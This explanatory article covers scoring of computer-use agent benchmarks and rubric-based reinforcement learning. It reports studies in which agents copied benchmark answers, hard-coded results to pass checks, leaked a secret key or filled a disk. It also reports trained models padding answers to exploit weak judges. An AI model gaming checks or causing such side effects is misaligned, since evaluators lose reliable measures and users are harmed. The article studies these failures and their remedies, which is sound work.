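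Final-state checks can still give credit for steps that make no sense alone, such as a confirmation email for a flight the agent never booked. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) links the criteria of each task so that a criterion fails automatically if one it depends on has failed. The partial score is the share of criteria that pass. This removes the credit for the email, but if the grader wrongly rejects the first of five linked criteria, the agent loses credit for all five.

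### Valid routes that fail

Graders sometimes reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people relabelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken, as when an agent had to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

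The original OSWorld, a predecessor with much shorter tasks, checks only the final state of the machine, yet it rejected valid solutions in 8 of the 57 runs examined. A check that ignores the route can still reject valid work if its designer allowed for only one acceptable result. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. That is a small sample, since a check with a true error rate of 10% would still make no errors in 24 runs about 8% of the time.

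Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their study doesn't show how often agents pass without doing the work. OSWorld 2.0 looked for both wrongful failures and wrongful passes. One task asks for the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the points along the way, so a driving route could earn credit.

### The same runs under two rules

The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, emails, bank records and a previous report. XLANG Lab publishes a full-completion score (the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes) and a partial score (the average share of available credit earned). In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 came first on both, with 20.6% for full completion and 54.8% for partial credit.

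The two scores together show how far the agent got on the tasks it failed:

average on unfinished tasks = (partial score − full completion) ÷ (1 − full completion)

For Claude Opus 4.8, this is 34.2 ÷ 79.4, or 43%. The table adds other systems. Its last three rows come from *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which takes most of its figures for other developers' models from published reports. In the paper's own system, also called RSIAgent, two open models practise in an environment and keep notes before the test.

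| System | Version of the test | Full completion | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6 | June, 108 tasks | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June, 108 tasks | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | June, 108 tasks | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June, 108 tasks | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June, 108 tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
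| GPT-5.6 Sol | August, 82 offline tasks | 28.1% | 64.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August, 82 offline tasks | 34.7% | 70.2% | 54% |
| RSIAgent | August, 82 offline tasks | 42.7% | 79.0% | 63% |

Partial credit is most informative at the top of the table, where models finished the fewest tasks. Kimi 2.6 finished five tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished nine. That difference could easily be luck, but their partial scores are 19 points apart. From GPT-5.5 down, full completion more than triples, while the gap between full and partial scores stays between 31 and 37 points. The ten-step calculation in the case for strict scoring shows a similar pattern. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) also fits this pattern. It reports 18.5% full completion and 48.4% partial credit for one model, and 21.2% and 53.3% for a larger one.

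GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit, but Opus finished about six more tasks, so their ranking depends on the scoring rule. This may be because GPT-5.5 earned some credit more often, while Opus finished a larger share of the tasks on which it earned any credit. In an analysis of one run per model, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. XLANG Lab concludes that the Claude models are better at turning progress into finished work, but a difference of six tasks is weak evidence for that. When Opus 4.7 could make only one tool call per step, it fully completed 13.9% of the tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.5, and its partial score hardly changed.

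Zhu and colleagues make the headline claim that their system, RSIAgent, outperforms closed models including GPT-6, but here too the ranking depends on the scoring method. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, RSIAgent leads GPT-6 Astra on partial credit, by 84.8% to 82.3%. Astra leads on full completion, by 52.2% to 50.8%, a difference of one task out of 67. The comparison also favours RSIAgent because it used the test tasks to guide its choice of practice exercises.

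None of the models that XLANG Lab plotted finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores on those tasks stayed high. A buyer who saw only the partial scores might expect these agents to finish a three-hour job.

### Why 72.6% and 20.6% don't compare

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the model on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so comparing it with the 20.6% from June would wrongly suggest that agents had more than tripled their success rate. The corresponding partial score for Claude Opus 4.8 is 54.8%. OpenAI also used the August release of the test, and only the tasks that work without internet access. The announcement reports the best result at any reasoning effort and gives no full-completion score for Astra.

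Claude Opus 5's reported scores show how much such choices matter. OpenAI's table gives it a partial score of 70.2%. Steel.dev, a company that runs a leaderboard for this benchmark, also lists 70.6% from Anthropic and 68.3% from Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the test. The AI company Vellum gives 75.4%, from Anthropic's later comparison with Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI says Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for that comparison. The scores span about seven points, while Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points in OpenAI's table.

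The number of runs also varies. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs, and Anthropic's 70.6% is the average of five. Among leaderboards, Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because it separates them better.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports full completions and average progress separately in its tests of hacking ability. One test is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten, so the seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18. Both numbers matter for judging the danger, because a human attacker could take over where an agent stops.

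### Rewards that can be earned in circles

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s. A program rewarded only for finishing a long task may never finish it by chance, and so never learn. A designer can add small rewards for progress, but the program may then learn to collect those instead of finishing the task.

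In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. If each metre closer earned one point, a circle that took the bicycle 20 metres closer and then 20 metres back would earn 20 points per lap, with no limit on the total.

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the situation is. For moving from s to s′, the program gets the extra reward:

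γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, each potential in the middle of a run is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, a lap earns 20 points on the way in and loses 20 on the way out.

The best behaviour stays the same only if the final potential doesn't depend on how the task ended, so designers usually set it to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every environment. Another form may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to know that task well to be sure.

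### Credit the agent keeps

The share of checkpoints an agent has passed can serve as a potential, Φ. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints. An agent that passes six and stops gets 0.1 for each, then loses 0.6 when the task ends. An agent that finishes gets 1 along the way, loses it at the end, and receives 1 for completing the task. The totals are 0 and 1, the same as under all-or-nothing scoring, but the learner gets useful signals early.

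In an evaluation, an agent keeps its partial credit, and that changes which behaviour scores best. Imagine an agent that can either play safe and certainly pass 60% of the checkpoints, or try a riskier approach with an even chance of finishing or achieving nothing:

| Scoring rule | Certain 60% | Even chance of all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checkpoints | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| TheAgentCompany's formula | 0.30 | 0.50 |
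| Pass at 60% of the score | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Full completion only | 0 | 0.50 |

If the score is the share of checkpoints passed, the best strategy is one that never finishes the task. The completion bonus in TheAgentCompany makes trying to finish the better strategy, but only when the chance of finishing is above 30%. A larger bonus lowers that threshold, and if the bonus is the entire score, even a 1% chance of finishing is worth taking.

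The third row is the rule in *AgencyBench* (2026), which counts a task as passed once the agent earns 60% of the possible score. This works like an overlap threshold for boxes, and an agent gains nothing by improving its work beyond the threshold. The rule is better suited to a draft that a person will revise than to a transfer of money.

Counting the best of several attempts favours risky agents. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) proposes MaxProgressRate@k, which takes the highest share of subgoals an agent achieves in k attempts. The cautious agent still gets 0.60, but the risky one averages 0.75 with two attempts and 0.875 with three. This measure suits someone who can run an agent several times and keep the best result, but it is misleading if every failed attempt leaves unwanted changes in the same calendar.

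The certain 60% can also be the right choice. A researcher who asks for data from 50 papers would probably prefer getting it from 30 to an even chance of all 50 or none, and PaperBench gives credit for partial replications of a paper on similar grounds. Giving the same credit becomes a problem when the steps have no value until the last one is done.

### What an idle agent scores

An agent that does nothing is the natural no-skill baseline. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a 2025 guide to building agent benchmarks, reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates a customer service desk. Some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. On those tasks, the grader can't distinguish an agent that understood the rules from one that never replied. An agent that passes half of the airline tasks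 is therefore only 12 percentage points ahead of one that does nothing.

SWE-bench avoids this problem because an idle agent fails the tests for the bug. Evaluators using τ-bench could likewise require a reply that explains the refusal.

Partial credit makes it more important to measure the score of an agent that does nothing, because a single checkpoint that passes at the start gives every agent points for no work. An evaluator can find these checkpoints by running the grader before the agent acts. In OSWorld 2.0, MiniMax M3 scored zero on 45% of the tasks, which suggests that many tasks give no credit for the starting state.

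When a task's first steps are easy, the benchmark needs another baseline: the score of an agent that does only those steps. One task in TheAgentCompany has checkpoints for downloading a software project, building it and starting a server. An agent that downloads every project named in its instructions and then stops would get credit for the first checkpoint even if it could not do the rest. If such an agent scores 15% on a benchmark, a model that scores 20% has shown very little ability beyond downloading.

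### What the logs contain

Even a strict check of the final state misses much of what happens during a run. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total. They then used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts and failures, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

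In eight known cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent found the benchmark's own answers online. Some agents also scored higher by guessing from common patterns than by doing the required search. On two scientific programming tests, agents wrote plausible results directly into the code to pass the checks. Partial credit would have rewarded much of this too, because a copied or invented value can pass a checkpoint as easily as a final test.

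Kapoor and colleagues also describe logs in which agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. They point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card number, although the consequences are very different. Checkpoints could make this worse. The agent that used the wrong card might pass three checks out of four, for finding the flight, entering the passenger's name and completing the purchase.

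Some failures had little to do with ability. In about 40% of the failed runs, the agent hit at least one obstacle, such as a browser crash or a missing file. Partial credit can reduce the penalty for a late crash, but an early one still brings the score close to zero. On AssistantBench, telling models not to guess lowered the accuracy of some, including Claude Opus 4.1, because they withheld uncertain answers that were correct.

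Logs also help explain success. Agents that tested or cross-checked their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Adding a checkpoint for such checks would be risky, because the finding is only a correlation and an agent could earn the credit by running a test and ignoring the result.

### When half a job is worse than none

Suppose an agent has to move a passenger to a later flight, and it cancels the old ticket but fails to buy the new one. With one checkpoint for each step, it gets 0.5, even though the passenger has lost their seat. Similarly, if an agent pays an invoice but stops before recording the payment, a clerk may pay it again. The links between criteria in WebArena-Pro don't remove the credit for cancelling the ticket, because that step comes first and passes.

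A score that reflects the passenger's interests would give 1 for a finished change, 0 for no change and −h for a cancellation alone, where h is the harm compared with the benefit of success. If the agent finishes with probability q and otherwise stops halfway, the expected value is:

q − (1 − q) × h

This is above zero only when q is greater than h ÷ (1 + h). If losing the seat is three times as bad as the new flight is good, the agent should start only when it is more than 75% likely to finish. The calculation is the same as for wrong-answer penalties, with starting the task in place of answering the question. An agent that finishes half the time averages 0.75 on the two checkpoints, but its average value to passengers is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.

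Full-completion scoring also gets this wrong, though less badly. It rightly gives the half-finished change zero, but it doesn't deduct points for the damage. The change scores the same as leaving the ticket alone, so an agent with a 10% chance of success still raises its expected score by trying.

### Subtracting for side effects

An agent can also do damage while finishing a task. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploaded a software project as asked but published a secret access key along with it. Another agent noticed that the computer had only 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. In runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Those figures are harder to interpret because a user may want the agent to take a faster route through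 a program's files.

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount for each kind of damage:

score = share of checkpoints − sum of penalties

The penalty for causing damage has to exceed everything the agent could earn by causing it. If uploading the project earns 0.3 and publishing the key subtracts 0.2, an agent that doesn't know how to remove the key still gains 0.1 by uploading the project. For severe harm, an evaluator can cancel all the credit for the task. As with rubrics, if the score can't fall below zero, an agent already at zero gets no penalty for further damage.

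To find side effects nobody listed in advance, an evaluator can compare the computer's state before and after the run and deduct points for any unexpected change. But this may again penalize valid methods, because the agent that cancelled an appointment and made a new one leaves an extra entry in the calendar's history, and many programs create temporary files. The comparison also can't show whether someone copied the secret key while it was public, so the evaluator needs the log as well.

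An agent that does nothing causes no side effects, so a side-effect score is informative only alongside a measure of completed work. OSWorld 2.0 reports safety separately from its two main scores. Similarly, OpenAI reports separate misbehaviour rates for its own models, 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Separate scores let a hospital and a hobbyist weigh the damage differently, but a leaderboard that ranks agents by partial score alone won't reflect that damage.

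Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing checkpoints according to what a person could use. Work that someone else can continue deserves credit, ideally in proportion to the time it saves. METR estimated this for code by asking how long a person would need to make it usable. Steps that cause harm when only some of them are completed should form one checkpoint. In the flight example, the agent would get full credit if the passenger has a seat on the later plane, zero if the original ticket is still valid, and a negative score if the passenger has no ticket. An agent that can't finish would then score higher by restoring the old booking than by leaving the change half done.

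## Does partial credit hold up when models are trained on it?

Choosing the right checkpoints or criteria matters more once a developer trains a model on the scores. In medicine and other subjects where no program can check an answer, developers now often use rubric scores as the reward. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge model scores each one against the criteria, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

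### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on 19,800 science questions. They trained on each set twice, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers to 300 test questions against the same criteria. The panel's marks were not used in training, so any gap between its score and the training judge's comes from a difference in judging.

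With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising long after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36. The model's score on HealthBench, whose criteria it hadn't trained on, peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper says a quarter, but the figures in its table give a fifth.) With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

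Mahmoud and colleagues measure the problem with an exploitation rate. They take the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit 25 steps earlier, and calculate how much of their weight went to criteria that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

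| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When they repeated the medical training with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models got higher overall scores from the panel but still had the same problem.

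Part of the rise probably comes from the slowdown in real learning, since false credits make up a larger share of new credits when fewer genuine ones are added. The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored a macro F1 of 80.2 out of 100, while GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, scored 79.7. When two judges are about equally accurate, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76.3, is stronger.

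Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, for example by warning of bleeding when the criterion also required an alternative painkiller. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer covered a related or broader topic instead of the specific point, for example by giving general advice about mixing medicines when the criterion required a warning about one combination. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the share due to each cause was nearly the same. Writing criteria that each test one thing, as GIM's experts did, should reduce errors of the first kind.

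In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. As a control, they deleted general statements and left the required content, and the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content thus reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting general statements with GPT-4o-mini, and by 25 with GPT-5.4-mini. Training a model with such a judge would give it little extra reward for supplying the required content.

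Many developers can't afford to run three strong judges throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely the same model was to produce those answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. It tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score gave no sign that training should stop.

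In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could read the criteria, about twice the 0.38 that the model trained with the weak judge scored without them.

### Judges that don't see the rubric

A model can also raise its score without any mistake by the judge, if the rubric leaves out things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one. With the rubric in front of them, the three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

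| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% for things it should avoid. An expert can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers became almost three times as long.

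However, the instructions for the judges who had no rubric favoured the untrained model. Under those instructions, a response that listed many items but got several wrong should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one, and the two models' responses differed in roughly this way. The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a majority winner. HealthBench gives more weight to things an answer should avoid (22.5%), which may explain some of the difference.

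The trained model made more false statements mainly because it made more statements. On a given question, answers that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). A patient who acts on any of the additional incorrect claims is still worse off with the longer answer.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

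*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes more of the problem to how points are added up. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics from the RubricHub collection, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether a response makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. The model never trained on the consensus criteria.

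Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, averaged over three training runs, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and checked every 50 steps, most of the fall had occurred by the first check. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that an emergency referral should not be buried in text.

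A weighted sum lets a model make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion worth 5 points, such as sending the patient to hospital, and five easy ones worth 2 points each, such as reminding the patient to drink water. An answer that meets only the five easy ones scores 10 out of 15, or 0.67.

An alternative is conjunctive grouping, in which a group of criteria earns credit only if the answer meets all of them. Grouping the critical criterion with two of the easy ones makes a group worth 9 points, and an answer that omits the hospital referral loses all 9. It earns only the 6 points for the other three criteria and scores 0.40.

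| Criteria the answer meets | Weighted sum | Critical one grouped with two easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the five easy ones | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Only the critical one and the two grouped with it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only the critical one | 0.33 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the second answer above the third, while grouping reverses the order. But grouping also gives zero to an answer that contains only a referral to hospital, which is harsh if the referral matters most.

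To see what training would reinforce, suppose the model meets the critical criterion with probability p and each easy one with probability q, independently of each other. Its expected scores are:

weighted sum: (5p + 10q) ÷ 15

grouped: (9pq² + 6q) ÷ 15

Under the weighted sum, the expected score rises by 5/15, or 0.33, per unit of p, however good the model is at everything else. With grouping, it rises by 9q²/15 per unit of p. For a model that meets the easy criteria 90% of the time, this is 0.49, so improving at the hard decision raises the score about 1.5 times as much as it does under the weighted sum. The gain from improving at one of the grouped easy criteria is 9pq/15. If the same model makes the right decision only 20% of the time, this gain is 0.11, compared with 0.13 under the weighted sum.

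Grouping can also weaken the signal. If q is 0.5, the gain from improving at the critical decision drops to 0.15, less than half of what the weighted sum gives, because the other two criteria usually don't both pass. The three ungrouped criteria still add as much to the score as before, since the group scores are still summed.

The researchers checked these incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of adding the test and deleting the advice are no larger than noise.

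With the same criteria grouped, mentioning an item no longer raised the reward (−0.3). But grouping didn't make the reward much more sensitive to a missing decision, since deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points.

### What a different aggregation recovers

The study's own method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Every paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition under which an answer gets no credit for that group, regardless of what else it contains. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. An answer gets no credit for the group on recognizing an emergency if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

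The researchers also trained models on several other versions of the reward:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
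| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost in training and slightly raised coverage, but its score of 36.8 was still well below the untrained model's. Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped, so neither length nor poorly chosen weights can explain most of the fall.

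The table supports the claim that how scores are combined matters, but it doesn't show that groups must be all-or-nothing, because a single overall mark and groups with partial credit both did as well as ProRubric. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude only that it helps to avoid scoring every criterion separately and adding up the results. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation between ProRubric's training runs (2.7).

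Strict grouping may also have been applied less strictly than its formula requires. The judge gave one verdict per group, and no program checked that every criterion in the group was met. That makes each group a criterion with several parts, the kind that Mahmoud and colleagues found judges most often credit wrongly. Judging each criterion separately and multiplying the verdicts would enforce the rule, but the study didn't test this.

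Another common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its original behaviour. Training on the weighted sum with a strong penalty kept appropriateness at 49.3 but raised coverage only to 28.4, so the model avoided harm mostly because it learned little. ProRubric with a milder penalty gave 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. It achieved about 70% of the coverage gain of the weighted sum alone, with about a fifth of the loss in appropriateness, which looks like a better trade-off than ProRubric alone.

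In medicine, fine-tuning the same model on sample answers worked better than any of these rewards. The answers came from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, and training on them raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, it lowered scores on tests of medical and scientific knowledge. The comparison also isn't clean, because the model picks up whatever skill went into the sample answers. Still, it shows that choosing answers by rubric score doesn't have to do the same damage as training against the score for hundreds of steps.

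### Subjects where answers got better

To compare medicine with other subjects, the researchers scored answers on four general criteria: whether a response deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids repetition and useless material, and separates well-supported claims from uncertain ones. They also had two judges compare the model trained on the weighted sum with the untrained model, without a rubric. The last two columns show how often the untrained model won, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

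| Subject | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

In writing, training on a weighted sum improved the answers by every measure in the table. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, though its score fell, mostly on the criterion for repetition and useless material. In science, the two judges reached opposite verdicts because the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro considered the extra material worth its length.

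The researchers' explanation is that medical rubrics make it too easy to earn points by mentioning things. In medicine, naming an item earned 32% as many points as adding real but unrequested substance, compared with 7% in writing and none in science, where a criterion might require deriving an energy threshold. But the writing rubrics also gave 18.9 points for unrequested substance, nearly as many as the medical ones, and the writing still improved. The study doesn't explain why. It covers only four subjects, and their rubrics differ in length and style as well as content, so it can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

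### Dropping criteria at random

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed version of the criteria. A model can meet a "well organized" criterion on every question by opening each answer with a tidy summary, and a reward that never changes reinforces this habit at every training step.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. During training, GPT-4o-mini scored all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, judged the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks.

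When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics with no criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Dropping half of the criteria raised the average over steps 400 to 600 by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 points in science. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine from dropping half, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none.

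Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the model trained with 50% dropout still fell from 69.8% to about 53%. This fits the mathematics, because randomly dropping criteria only adds noise. Apart from an overall scale, each criterion's average contribution to the training signal stays the same, so easy criteria can still make up for a missed critical one on average. In medicine, the peaks were almost the same with and without dropout. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop, since one who had stopped the ordinary training at step 240 would have had about as good a model.

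Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues found that dropping similar criteria together worked better in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differ most did worse than no intervention, with 27.0% in medicine compared with 28.2%. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences like that one may be due to chance.

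### Revising the rubric

Fan and Yoon instead change the rubric as the model learns. After each stage of training, their system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, and a language model clarifies wording that has let empty answers earn credit. For example, "considers the patient's location" becomes "asks for the patient's location", so that remarking on regional differences no longer earns the credit. The system accepts a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to reference verdicts on separate cases. It also gives an answer three marks on each criterion, for satisfying it, containing the required content and supporting that content with evidence, and limits the credit to the lowest of the three.

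Compared with training on a fixed judge, a system that revises its rubric during training raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points, and scores on HealthBench's hard questions by 2.5 to 3.2 points. It's unclear how much of these gains came from revising the rubric, because the system also changes facts in the training questions and rewards answers that a second model can use to answer multiple-choice questions. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the model adapt to each other, the criteria can drift from their original purpose.

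Researchers can also repair a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In the paper's example, the original rubric checks only whether the answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, while the repaired rubric also checks the extra claim.

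On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written by a model in a single attempt. Revising the rubrics with ordinary answers instead of deliberately deceptive ones gave only 72.8%. However, ranking ready-made answers is an easier test than withstanding a model that trains against the rubric. The paper also reports the best results after training in 13 of 15 settings, which is more relevant but doesn't show that the models stopped gaming the rubric.

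### Judge errors, missing criteria or the sum

Experiments that changed one thing at a time support each of the three explanations. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the weak judge with the strong one, the loss in overall quality on the 1-to-7 scale fell from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Judge errors therefore seem to account for more than half of the loss in these experiments, though the researchers ran each training only once.

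*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* holds the training judge fixed, so it can't measure that effect. It does allow a comparison of the other two explanations. In an additional test, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This gave the following appropriateness scores, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model:

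| Aggregation | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the missing criterion to a weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the original criteria without rewriting them (8.9 points). Doing both recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points, so the two gains mostly add up. The added criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected, and the researchers leave it out of ProRubric for that reason. Even so, the result weakens their claim that aggregation is the main fault.

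The explanations also overlap. A rubric needs fewer criteria against padding if padding can't make up for a missed decision, and a judge that credits vague statements makes easy criteria even easier to meet. A developer would do best to use a strong judge, include criteria for what an answer should leave out, and avoid summing dozens of separate points. Reweighting alone failed in both studies that tested it.

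### Benchmarks outside the training data

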